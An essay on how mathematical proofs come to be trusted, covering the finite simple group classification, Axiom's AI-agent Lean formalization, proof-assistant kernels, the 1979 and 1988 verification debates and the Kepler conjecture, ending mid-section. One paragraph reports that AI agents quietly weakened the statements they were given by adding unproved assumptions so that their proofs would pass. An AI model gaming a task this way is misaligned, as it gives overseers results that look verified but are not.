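Even without gaps, the original proof was hard for anyone outside the field to check. Some articles cited others that never appeared in print. Aschbacher added that the proofs of some "well-known" results were not in the literature. Group theorists who had worked on the classification knew these arguments, or knew whom to ask, but later readers would have only the articles.

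In the early 1980s Gorenstein and Richard Lyons planned a series of books that would contain the whole proof, apart from a short list of background results. Solomon joined them in 1982. This second-generation proof also simplifies the argument, for instance by dividing odd groups from even groups at a more convenient point. Aschbacher and Smith proved their theorem in a form general enough for use in the new series.

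Gorenstein died in August 1992, before the first volume of the series appeared. Six volumes came out between 1994 and 2005, and the seventh in 2018. Solomon then expected twelve in all and hoped to finish by 2023, the sixtieth anniversary of Feit and Thompson's theorem. Fukui reports that the series was still unfinished in November 2026. In 2015, Scientific American described Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon as ageing mathematicians trying to preserve the proof before they died. The four had by then published a 350-page overview, which can guide a reader through the articles but cannot replace them.

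Solomon's progress report also shows how much later work relied on the theorem. A certain result about finite groups would make one of the remaining cases easier. Ramón Flores and Richard Foote had already proved a more general theorem, but their proof uses the classification. Citing it would have made the new proof circular, so its authors had to look for another argument.

### Axiom's formal proof

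A formal proof was another way to preserve the argument, but it long seemed out of reach. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of conversations among users of the proof assistant Lean, one participant thought that people had no hope of formalizing the classification because of its length, and suggested it as a challenge for AI. By August 2026 a team led from Tsinghua University had used AI to formalize four of the key theorems, including Feit and Thompson's, in 994,000 lines. 韩 (2026) reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the team still considered the full proof enormously far off.

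Less than two months later, on 26 October, the company Axiom Math released a complete formal proof. Dozens of AI agents had written it in 24 days under the direction of mathematicians and engineers, building in part on the Tsinghua team's code. The proof has 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that it follows the first-generation proof. The plan they first gave the agents drew on 139 papers and books, while the finished project lists 715.

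Early on, agents often added an assumption to the statement they had been given and proved the easier version. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusions did follow from the assumptions, but nobody had proved the assumptions. The team had to delete tens of thousands of lines built on such results, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). On 13 October, the agents were still producing code, but the team completed only one milestone. It then divided the remaining work into smaller tasks and required the agents to explain how the pieces would combine into the result they needed.

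The finished proof contains no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean, and depends only on Lean's standard axioms. Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies proofs, has checked every step.

Writing out every step also exposed mistakes in the published work. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 departures from the literature that needed real attention. One involved a lemma in Aschbacher and Smith's volumes, under which two quantities are always equal. The agents found a group for which one of them is 1 when it would have to be 2. An inequality could replace the equation, but later steps relied on equality, so the team extended an earlier argument to cover the affected cases.

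The most serious mistake was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains the term in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Every finite group G has a largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements, written O(G). (A normal subgroup is one by which a group can be split, like the four rotations of the cube that leave the axes in place.) G is unbalanced if it has an involution with centralizer C such that O(C) is not contained in O(G). If G is simple and not cyclic, O(G) contains only the identity, so G is unbalanced whenever some O(C) contains anything more. When O(C) contains more than the identity, it is harder to identify G from its centralizers, so the classification needs a list of the unbalanced groups.

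Walter assumed that a certain operation on the groups of one family always led to simple groups in the same family. The agents found that the operation could turn PSL₂(49), a group of matrices over a number system with 49 elements, into PSL₂(7), which lies outside the family. The theorem was true, but this proof did not work. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, and the idea for a repair came from a theory Solomon had proposed in 1976. The agents completed the repair by proving a new theorem. After the project was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter route that did not need the new theorem.

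The journal editors Greiffenhagen interviewed expected mistakes to surface when other people used a result. But use was unlikely to expose this mistake, because the Unbalanced Group Theorem is true, and nobody who relied on it would have run into a contradiction, however faulty the proof.

### What the formal statement means

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that the formal statement is the classification theorem. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains why this is difficult. The statement is only a few lines long, in an AI-written library called Tau Ceti, but the file containing it imports more than 250,000 lines of other code. About 5,600 of these are crucial because they contain the definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups. Buzzard had not met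 anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully, and Axiom's repository describes its review status as the team's own assessment.

Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code meant to define the Monster defined some other group by mistake, the real Monster would be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and the proof could not have succeeded. The same goes for any mistake that leaves out a real simple group.

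A mistake that made the list too long would not stop the proof. If the list included a group that was not simple, every finite simple group would still be on it. If the definition of one of the infinite families were loose enough to admit any group, the theorem would be trivial. The kernel would accept the proof in either case, so a person still has to read the definitions.

Other formal work can make this easier. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) gives separate constructions of 15 sporadic groups, not including the Monster, and eight of the infinite families, with formal proofs of their size and simplicity. A Lean proof that these groups match Tau Ceti's would independently test many of the definitions. The remaining reading is far more manageable than the original 15,000 pages, and one competent person could do it.

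### Wiles, Perelman and Mochizuki

Group theorists accepted the classification decades before a machine checked it, trusting specialists who each knew part of the proof. Mathematicians rely on the same kind of trust when a proof has a single author, but in those cases it is easier to see what earns that trust. Wiles, Perelman and Mochizuki each worked on a famous problem and produced an argument that only a few people could judge.

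Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993 and later agreed that Katz's questions had exposed a gap. He repaired it with Richard Taylor, and their two papers filled an issue of the *Annals of Mathematics* in May 1995. Fukui calls this refereeing at its best and notes that the circumstances were unusual, since the best possible experts were reading the most important result in decades. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of the theorem written by its AI model Claude.

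Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture had no referee, so the mathematicians who wrote it out at length checked it instead. Several teams wrote such accounts separately, and each had to reconstruct every step. One account, by Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, takes up more than 300 journal pages. This is a stricter test than refereeing normally is, because a referee can skip steps that look routine. Perelman declined the Fields Medal in 2006 and the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize in 2010.

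Mochizuki posted his four papers on the abc conjecture in 2012. He was chief editor of the journal that published them, *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, so a special committee that excluded him decided whether to accept them. Scholze and Stix had reported a gap at one step, Corollary 3.12, and most number theorists found their objection more persuasive than the journal's approval.

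Mochizuki denied that there was a gap. He replied that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood the theory, and that in simplifying it they had treated certain copies of objects as identical when his argument has to keep them apart. He could in principle be right, because simplifying a sound argument can break it. But Scholze and Stix had pointed to a specific step, and his reply did not enable other experts to carry out that step themselves.

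This is the main difference from Perelman's case, where experts who had never worked with him could rebuild his proof from what he had posted. A referee's approval of a published paper gives other mathematicians reason to believe that somebody has followed the argument, but that approval counts for little when leading experts have tried to follow the argument and can say where they failed.

Nobody has formalized Mochizuki's argument. Doing so would mean stating exactly which copies of an object count as the same and then deriving Corollary 3.12 from those definitions. A successful derivation would answer Scholze and Stix if both sides agreed that the definitions were right. A failed attempt would settle less, since Mochizuki could say that whoever wrote the definitions had also misunderstood the theory.

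## Formal verification, 1972 to 2022

A formal version of Mochizuki's argument would settle the dispute only if both sides trusted the software that checked it. Proof assistants, the programs people use to write and check formal proofs, are large and have bugs like other software. Since the 1970s, their designers have tried to design them so that users need to trust only a small kernel, the part of the program that checks each step of a proof.

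### How a kernel works

Proof assistants grew partly out of attempts to prove that computer programs do what they should. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, notes that Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1948. In 1972 Robin Milner, a British computer scientist then at Stanford, wrote a proof checker called LCF, short for Logic for Computable Functions. According to his later colleague Mike Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, LCF stored every step of a proof, and the steps soon filled the computer's memory.

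Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and started work on a successor that stored each theorem but not the steps of its proof. Since nobody could check those steps afterward, the program had to make it impossible to obtain a theorem except by proving it. Milner designed a programming language, ML, for this purpose. Every piece of data in ML has a type, such as number or text, and the language rejects programs that mix types up. Milner made "theorem" a type. A program can create a theorem only by starting from axioms and applying a few built-in functions, each of which carries out one rule of logic. These functions make up the kernel. The rest of the program can call the kernel to apply a rule, but it cannot create a theorem by itself.

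A user can prove that "p and q" implies "q and p", for any two statements p and q, in five steps.

| Step | Rule | Theorem the kernel creates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any statement follows from itself | "p and q" follows from "p and q" |
| 2 | Take the second half of an "and" (in step 1) | q follows from "p and q" |
| 3 | Take the first half of an "and" (in step 1) | p follows from "p and q" |
| 4 | Join two theorems with "and" (steps 2 and 3) | "q and p" follows from "p and q" |
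| 5 | Turn an assumption into a condition | "p and q" implies "q and p" |

At each step the kernel checks only that the rule fits the theorems it is applied to. The rule in step 2, for example, works only on a theorem whose conclusion is an "and" statement.

Users write long proofs with tactics rather than one rule at a time. Tactics are programs that start from the goal, break it into simpler goals and eventually call the kernel. A tactic can be long and full of mistakes, and it may fail to produce a proof, but it cannot produce a false theorem as long as the kernel is sound. The kernel can be very short. HOL Light, a later system with this design, has a kernel of fewer than 500 lines, and *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof* reports that its creator, John Harrison, checked the code with other proof checkers.

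A small kernel can still be wrong. Gordon's HOL, a descendant of LCF, let users introduce new concepts by definition. The first rules for definitions seemed obviously correct, but Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that a user could define a constant and then prove it equal to both true and false. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every theorem in the system was in doubt. Extra conditions on definitions fixed the problem, and the logician Andrew Pitts then proved on paper that the corrected rules were safe. Researchers were still finding bugs in kernels in 2026.

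### Checking a proof with a second program

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who started a project called Automath in the late 1960s, wanted to keep the whole proof so that a different program could check it. Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk later named this requirement the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant meets it if a small, independent program can check its proofs. A sceptic can write that program, and so doesn't have to trust the proof assistant or anyone who used it.

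Coq, now called Rocq, and Lean both have a kernel and also store proofs in full. This is the earlier example in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement. For any statements p and q, given a proof h of "p and q", there is a proof of "q and p". The second line is the proof, which takes the half of h that proves q and the half that proves p and joins them in that order. The kernel works out what this expression proves and confirms that it matches the statement. If the halves were in the other order, the expression would prove "p and q", and the kernel would reject it. Because the expression is stored in full, another program can repeat the check.

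Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, compares the two approaches in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (2022). Someone who doubts an LCF-style system still has to trust its kernel, because there is no stored proof to check elsewhere. Storing proofs has a drawback too, since they have grown about as fast as computer memory. Paulson would like to add a third safeguard, formal proofs that people can read, because a second checker is still "a great heap of computer code" to a mathematician who distrusts computers. Reading a proof can also expose a bad definition, because the steps then do not go as expected.

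### Axioms and definitions

Even a perfect checker shows only that a theorem follows from certain axioms. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and three axioms are standard. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets users treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. The third, the axiom of choice, allows a proof to pick an object of some kind once it has shown that one exists. An unfinished step, marked "sorry", appears in the list as an extra axiom. If the list contains any axiom beyond the standard three, readers know that something may be missing.

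There is also good reason to trust the logic behind Lean. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) cites a 1997 result by Benjamin Werner, who showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a logic of this kind and back. The translation back requires set theory to have additional, very large infinite sets. Someone who accepts the usual foundations of mathematics therefore has to accept little more to trust Lean's logic.

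The definitions are harder to check. DeDeo and Duede describe an early attempt to prove the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in Isabelle. The definition of "prime" was wrong and no number met it, so the proof was valid but the theorem applied to no numbers. People who formalize mathematics guard against this by testing definitions on familiar examples, much as programmers test software.

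In a 1991 passage quoted in *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (2025), de Bruijn wrote that referees of formal proofs "need not bother about correctness" and could judge whether a paper was interesting and new. In practice, referees still have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

### The 1979 dispute

In 1979 it was far from clear that formal proofs would ever persuade anyone. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that proofs of programs never would. They began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. An author explains the proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers then restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it elsewhere, and confidence in the theorem grows if the proof holds up.

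In one of their examples, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that agreed with the American result, and the Japanese group reconsidered its own.

De Millo and colleagues argued that a formal proof about a program could not go through this process because nobody would read it. It might have 20,000 lines and contain no idea that anyone would want to tell a colleague about, so people would have to believe it blindly or not at all. They also pointed out that users' requirements are informal, so no formal proof can show that the specification, the exact description of what the program should do, captures them. Their third objection was that real programs change all the time, and nobody could be sure a proof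 would still hold after a small change. They did not think anyone would ever verify a large working system.

In November 1979 *Communications of the ACM*, which had published the paper, printed replies under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Several readers were delighted with the paper, but Lamport objected that a program without any demonstration that it is correct is only a conjecture, and that a general election cannot decide whether a theorem is correct.

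The computer scientist W. D. Maurer answered the paper point by point. He agreed that nobody could prove that a specification is what users want, but said that it was still worth proving that the program meets the specification. He denied that people needed to read the formal proof, since programmers trust a compiler without reading the machine code it produces. He also thought that a small change to a program usually requires only a small change to its proof.

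De Millo and colleagues responded that there was no objective evidence that proving programs correct worked better than ordinary testing. That was a fair point in 1979, when even Maurer said it would cost about $10,000 to verify a two-page program for writing cheques.

Later work contradicted their view that large formal proofs were infeasible. They had cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures would take about 2,000 pages, even if it assumed set theory and elementary analysis. In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk found that formal versions of three ordinary mathematical texts were about four times as long as the originals. Formal proofs can be this short because they cite earlier theorems, as Maurer had said they would. In 2009 a team in Australia finished verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. A million lines of Isabelle proofs now support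 it, according to Paulson's *50 years of proof assistants* (2025).

But the point about specifications has held up. The Isabelle definition with no primes is a mathematical example of the same problem. A machine can check the steps, but people still have to check the statement and its definitions through the process that De Millo and colleagues described.

### Fetzer and the physical machine

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer published a more radical objection, *Program Verification*, in the same magazine. He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but that a running program is a physical process, so no proof can guarantee how it will perform, even in theory.

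In a letter published in March 1989, *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field claimed to offer an absolute guarantee. Fetzer, who called them "The Gang of Ten", replied that leading computer scientists such as Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had claimed just that. The editor noted that four computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had been revised four times. Both sides thought that a proof could not guarantee how a machine would behave, but they disagreed about whether anyone had said it could.

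Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares verified programs with physics. Newton proved theorems about a mathematical model of the planets, and the model was accurate enough to be useful. A verified program likewise comes with a theorem about a model of the computer, so it still needs testing. The seL4 developers test the parts their proof assumes are correct, how fast the system runs, and whether it has the functions users wanted. Researchers who tested CompCert, a verified C compiler, found bugs only in its unverified parts.

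A theorem about whole numbers does not describe a machine, so Fetzer's gap affects only the check, which takes place on a physical computer. Tymoczko had made this objection to the four-colour proof. The computer scientist Georges Gonthier answered it in an article quoted in Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*. He wrote that the validity of a formal proof is a mathematical fact that a different program can check, and that there is evidence that the second program works because it has run on many other inputs. Gonthier thus accepted that some of the evidence comes from observation, but that evidence concerns a small program that people use every day, whereas Appel and Haken's program had one purpose.

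The sociologist Donald MacKenzie covers both disputes in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history based on interviews with leading figures in the field. He attributes much of the early interest in automated proof to the need to predict how computers would behave when lives or national security depended on them, and describes the role of organizations such as the US National Security Agency. He argues that there are now two ideals of proof, the traditional argument by and for mathematicians and the formal proof checked by a machine, and that machine checking does not remove the need to trust people's collective judgement. A reviewer in Times Higher Education (*Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, 2002) thought that 50 years of work had produced nothing of significant practical use, but verified compilers and operating systems appeared within a decade.

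### The four-colour theorem in Coq

Proof assistants were not ready for serious mathematics until the 1990s. Paulson recalls that in 1985 his own system, Cambridge LCF, had no negative numbers and no way to write 2 + 2 = 4. A fault in Intel's Pentium chip helped to change this. In 1994 users found that the chip made mistakes in division, and the recall cost Intel nearly half a billion dollars. Harrison, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, decided to verify computer arithmetic, which required a formal theory of the real numbers. His 1996 thesis included limits, derivatives and integrals.

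Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem took several years, and he worked with Benjamin Werner for part of that time. Science reported the result in early 2005 as a sign that proof assistants were no longer toys. Gonthier started from the 1990s proof by Robertson and colleagues. In a passage quoted by the logician Richard Zach, he said that his work removed that proof's "two weakest links", which were the hand checks of some of the arguments about cases and of whether the computer programs correctly filled in the rest.

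Gonthier wrote a program inside Coq that tests whether a configuration is reducible, then proved in Coq that whenever the program returns "yes", the configuration is reducible. After that, the kernel only had to run the program on each of the 633 configurations. A mistake in the reducibility program had been the main worry about Appel and Haken's proof. In Gonthier's version, such a mistake would have made the theorem about the program impossible to prove. The disadvantage is that Coq's kernel has to run programs efficiently, so it is larger than HOL Light's.

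Arguments made with pictures posed a different kind of problem. Kempe's method depends on the fact that a closed loop has an inside and an outside, which is obvious from a drawing but hard to prove for curves in general. Gonthier replaced drawings with hypermaps, which are finite collections of points with rules that give the next point around a vertex, an edge or a region. He defined a map that fits in the plane as one that satisfies Euler's formula. In *The Four Colour Theorem* (2008), Gonthier reports that this approach greatly simplified the proof and supplied a substitute for the fact about loops.

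Paulson thinks nobody could doubt the theorem any more. He seems right about its correctness, although the proof still did not explain why four colours are enough.

### The odd order theorem

Gonthier's next project, a machine-checked proof of the odd order theorem, relied much more on existing theory. Feit and Thompson had proved that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that it splits entirely into cyclic groups of prime order. Their theorem was the first major step in the classification of finite simple groups. Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues report in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* that the work took 15 people six years. According to ezyang's 2012 post *This is really the End*, Gonthier added the last component on 20 September 2012 with the message that gave the post its title.

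Davenport, Poonen and colleagues (2018) report in *Machine-Assisted Proofs ICM 2018 Panel* that Gonthier's team worked mainly from two later books that simplified and clarified Feit and Thompson's argument, rather than directly from the original paper. When Davenport asked Gonthier about formalizing the whole classification, he answered that nobody had yet simplified and clarified the rest of the proof in the same way.

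The libraries the team had to write first may have been the most useful product. They cover finite groups, linear algebra and other standard subjects, and people can reuse them to prove different theorems. The finished proof uses no axioms beyond Coq's own rules.

The team also made the theorem's statement easier to check. Rocq's *coq-mathcomp-odd-order*, the page for the software package, gives the theorem in two forms. One takes a single line but relies on the library's definitions of a group and of "solvable". The other spells out everything it needs, so a reader does not have to study the library. A Lean proof from July 2026 used a different approach. According to Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, a public benchmark already included a statement of the theorem, and a program checked the new proof against it. The people who wrote the proof therefore could not have made the statement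 easier to prove.

### A 200-terabyte certificate

Bright and colleagues' certificate for the projective plane had a famous predecessor concerning Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². The American mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a prize for settling whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that this is impossible. It can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

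Anyone can check that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue without a single-colour Pythagorean triple by going through the triples in a listed colouring. Showing that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825 is much harder, because the number of ways to colour them has 2,356 digits. Heule and his colleagues expressed the problem as logical conditions. In each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, at least one number must be red and at least one must be blue. A SAT solver then had to show that no colouring meets all the conditions.

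The solver does this by adding new conditions that follow from the old ones until it reaches a contradiction. Suppose it already has the conditions "3 or 4 is red" and "3 is red or 4 is blue". It can then add "3 is red". A checker can confirm this by assuming that 3 is blue. The first condition then makes 4 red and the second makes it blue, which is impossible. The solver has to find useful conditions among an enormous number of possibilities, and is a complicated program with many shortcuts. The checker only follows forced choices like these, so it can be simple.

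The search took about two days on 800 processor cores. The record of its deductions was almost 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. The three researchers also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can reconstruct the full record. The program did not check the translation of the problem from triples into logic. Luís Cruz-Filipe and two colleagues later formalized the translation in Coq, proved that a checker was correct, and used it to verify the result again.

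### Thurston and the Liquid Tensor Experiment

Nobody is likely to learn from 200 terabytes of deductions why the colouring fails at 7,825. The American geometer William Thurston had argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians are really after this kind of understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of how they advance it. He thought few critics of Appel and Haken's proof doubted that it was correct, but they wanted to understand the result as well as know that it was true.

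In the 1970s Thurston quickly proved a series of important theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the subject, partly because they expected him to solve all the remaining problems. He came to think they had wanted a way of understanding foliations more than a list of answers. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and many others joined in. He considered formal proofs out of reach and mostly irrelevant at the time, because mathematicians already had good ways of checking one another's work.

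De Millo and colleagues had also stressed communication, but they went further and concluded that people could not rationally be confident in a proof nobody reads. The four-colour proof in Coq is good evidence against that conclusion. It isn't evidence against Thurston's view, because he could accept that the proof was correct and still find it unsatisfying.

Formalizing a proof can sometimes improve understanding. In *About the Cover*, Casselman (2008) cites Gonthier's hypermaps as an example of how the effort to make a proof rigorous enough for a computer often makes it clearer to people. The Liquid Tensor Experiment is a stronger example because it began with a mathematician who was unsure of his own proof.

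In December 2020 Scholze, one of the two mathematicians who had reported the gap in Mochizuki's work, asked the Lean community to check a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. It concerned liquid vector spaces, part of a new framework for applying the methods of algebra to the real numbers. Scholze thought it might be his most important theorem, but the proof was so intricate that he still had small doubts. Study groups around the world were reading the theory, but as far as he knew, all had stopped before this proof. He had good reason to worry that a referee would not check it closely either.

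Johan Commelin led a group of volunteers who worked with Scholze. They wrote a detailed plan of the proof, divided it into small statements and formalized these one at a time. By the end of May 2021 they had checked the step that worried Scholze most, and they completed the whole theorem in July 2022. They found only small inaccuracies. Paulson describes the project as the first time that machine assistance confirmed new mathematics about which a Fields Medallist had concerns.

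The project also drew attention to Lean. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls 2021 a big year for the software. That autumn the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre devoted to it. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, has grown to nearly 300,000 theorems by more than 700 contributors, according to Hales.

Both Commelin and Scholze learned something about the mathematics. Commelin found that a simpler construction could replace a complicated part of the original argument. Scholze had not understood why the proof had to use a different number system instead of the real numbers. While the volunteers were formalizing the geometry, he realized that the change turned a problem about non-convex shapes, which are hard to handle because they can have dents, into one about convex shapes.

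## The Kepler conjecture, 1998 to 2017

Thomas Hales started a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture because twelve referees had spent about four years on his original proof and still could not certify it. Almost eighteen years later, Scholze wanted a formal proof of his own argument, partly because he doubted that a referee would check it closely.

Hales had proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal balls fills more than about 74.05% of space. Johannes Kepler stated it in a 1611 booklet on the shape of snowflakes. He had in mind the way grocers stack oranges, which mathematicians call face-centred cubic packing. It is a grid of cubes with a ball centred on every corner and in the middle of every face. The balls touch along the diagonal of each face, so if their radius is 1, the diagonal is 4 long, the sides are 2√2 and the cube has a volume of 16√2, or about 22.63.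 The cube contains an eighth of each of the eight corner balls and half of each of the six face balls, which makes four balls with a total volume of 16π/3, or about 16.76. The balls therefore fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74.05%. Stacking the same layers in a different order can give the same density.

Carl Friedrich Gauss proved this in 1831 for packings whose centres form a regular lattice. Irregular packings are much harder, because infinitely many balls can move independently. *An Overview of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 1998) lists the upper limits on density that mathematicians had proved for all packings, which fell from 88.4% in 1919 to 77.97% in 1958 and 77.31% in 1993.

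### From infinitely many balls to a list of graphs

A natural first approach to the conjecture works for discs in the plane but fails for balls in space. It gives each ball a cell, the region of space closer to its centre than to any other centre. In the face-centred cubic packing every cell has a volume of about 5.66, and the conjecture would follow if no cell in any packing could be smaller. But twelve balls can surround another so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron with a volume of only 5.55. If such cells could fill space, the balls would occupy 75.5% of it, but regular dodecahedra do not fit together without gaps, so larger cells have to offset the smaller ones.

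In 1953 the Hungarian mathematician László Fejes Tóth proposed averaging the volume of a cell with those of its neighbours, up to 13 cells in all. He later suggested using computers. Hales, who worked full-time on the problem from 1994, instead combined cells with tetrahedra that have ball centres as their corners, and gave the pieces around each ball a score. He and his student Samuel Ferguson adjusted the pieces and the scoring until the conjecture would follow if no arrangement around a single ball scored higher than the face-centred cubic one. This reduced the problem to one ball and its close neighbours, with nearly 150 variables. The approach was risky because a single arrangement with a higher score would have ruined the method without disproving the conjecture.

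Hales next turned each arrangement into a graph with a vertex for each close neighbour of the central ball and, roughly, an edge between any two neighbours that are close to each other. He proved that the graph of any counterexample must satisfy a list of conditions, and called graphs that satisfy them tame. A computer program generated the tame graphs by starting from a polygon and dividing its interior into smaller and smaller faces. It abandoned a graph once it could no longer lead to a tame one. The program produced a list of about 5,000 graphs.

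Ferguson dealt separately with one of the arrangements, a pentagonal prism. It had already refuted one of Fejes Tóth's conjectures and came close to refuting several versions of Hales's.

### Ruling out the graphs

If a counterexample had one of these graphs, the distances and angles between its balls would have to satisfy many inequalities at once. Inequalities with squares, square roots or angles are hard to handle together, so Hales replaced each such expression with a new variable. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2015), the official account by Hales, Adams and colleagues of the later formal proof, gives a small example. Suppose that x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Writing y for x² gives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which is impossible because x + y is at least 6. Dropping the requirement that y equals x² can only add solutions, so if the simpler system has none, neither does the original.

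Problems of this simpler kind, in which variables are only multiplied by constants and added together, are called linear programs. A computer can prove that a linear program has no solution by finding multipliers that combine its conditions into a contradiction, and these multipliers serve as a certificate. In another of the account's examples, the conditions are x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0. Multiplying the first by 0.7 and adding the second gives 1.7x + 0.006y ≤ 8.205. But x is at least 5 and y is at least 0, so the left side must be at least 8.5, which is a contradiction.

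Hales's proof used nearly 100,000 linear programs, typically with 100 to 200 variables and 1,000 to 2,000 constraints each. General linear programs cut the list of graphs to fewer than 100. He eliminated the remaining graphs one at a time, dividing a graph into cases when a single program was not enough.

The linear programs depended on about a thousand inequalities involving lengths, angles and volumes, usually with up to six variables, one for each edge of a tetrahedron. Testing an inequality at many points would not prove it, because it might fail between them, and computers also round their results. Hales therefore used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up.

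Suppose we want to prove that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Over that range, arctan x lies between 0.785 and 1.108, so the difference lies between 1 − 1.108 = −0.108 and 2 − 0.785 = 1.215. These bounds don't prove the inequality because the lower one combines the smallest x with the largest arctan x, which never occur together. Splitting the range in half gives tighter bounds. From 1 to 1.5, arctan x is at most 0.983, so the difference is at least 1 − 0.983 = 0.017. From 1.5 to 2, the difference is at least 1.5 − 1.108 = 0.392. Both lower bounds are positive, so the inequality holds for every x from 1 to 2.

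With six variables, the number of pieces can become enormous. Hales and Ferguson reduced it by also calculating how fast a function can change. In this example, the value at 1.5, together with limits on the slope and on how quickly the slope changes, shows that x − arctan x lies between 0.108 and 0.927 on the whole range, without splitting the range.

In August 1998 Hales and Ferguson announced the proof, which had about 250 pages of conventional argument and more than 3 gigabytes of code and data. In *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2009), Hales, Harrison and colleagues counted well over 50,000 lines in Hales's programs. Ferguson had written another 137,000, many of them duplicates. The programs for the 1990s proof of the four-colour theorem had fewer than 3,000 lines.

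### Twelve referees

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, invited Hales to submit the proof. The *Annals*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field, had decided a few years earlier to accept computer-assisted proofs. MacPherson's main reason for accepting them was that computers were the only way to prove some interesting theorems (Thomas 2004, *Welcome to the maths lab*). The journal's policy was to have teams of referees check the computer parts thoroughly, and this had worked for earlier papers. It appointed twelve referees for the Kepler conjecture, while most journals use one to three. Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son, led them from Budapest, where much of the work took place in a seminar that ran for three years.

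While the review was under way, Hales told the University of Pittsburgh's University Times that the referees had to check every step, including the code. The referees reconstructed the reasoning behind each part of the proof, studied the assumptions and logic of the programs, and ran some computer experiments. Whenever they examined a specific claim in detail, they found it essentially correct. But they could not check every step, because nobody could read 3 gigabytes of code and data. According to the 2009 revision, they gave only "a passing glance" to the more than 2,000 lines of Java that generated the graphs.

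After about four years, Fejes Tóth reported that the referees were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not certify it completely. The figure was a judgment rather than a calculation. Checking a sample of claims is a good way to find out whether a proof has many mistakes, but it can easily miss a single one. One overlooked case could invalidate a proof that works by eliminating every case.

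MacPherson wrote to Hales that the referees would never be able to certify the proof because they had "run out of energy". He wondered whether a clearer manuscript might have led to a definite answer. The submission was a set of papers written as the work progressed, and their notation and definitions changed from one to the next. MacPherson had asked for a revision, but Hales and Ferguson did not want to spend another year on it. The difficulty therefore came partly from the way they had written the proof and partly from the nature of the argument. MacPherson quoted Ian Stewart, who had also complained about the four-colour proof, as saying that Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem resembled *War and Peace* while Hales's resembled a telephone directory.

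The editors first planned to print the paper with a note warning that proofs of this type might be impossible to review in full. Hales was unhappy with this. According to Techdirt's *Do You Trust Computer Mathematicians?* (2004), which summarises a New York Times report, there was also reluctance to make what might be a very good proof look less valid just because nobody could review all of it. The *Annals* published an abridged version in November 2005, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry*, a more specialised journal, published the full proof in July 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it.

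### Hsiang's published proof

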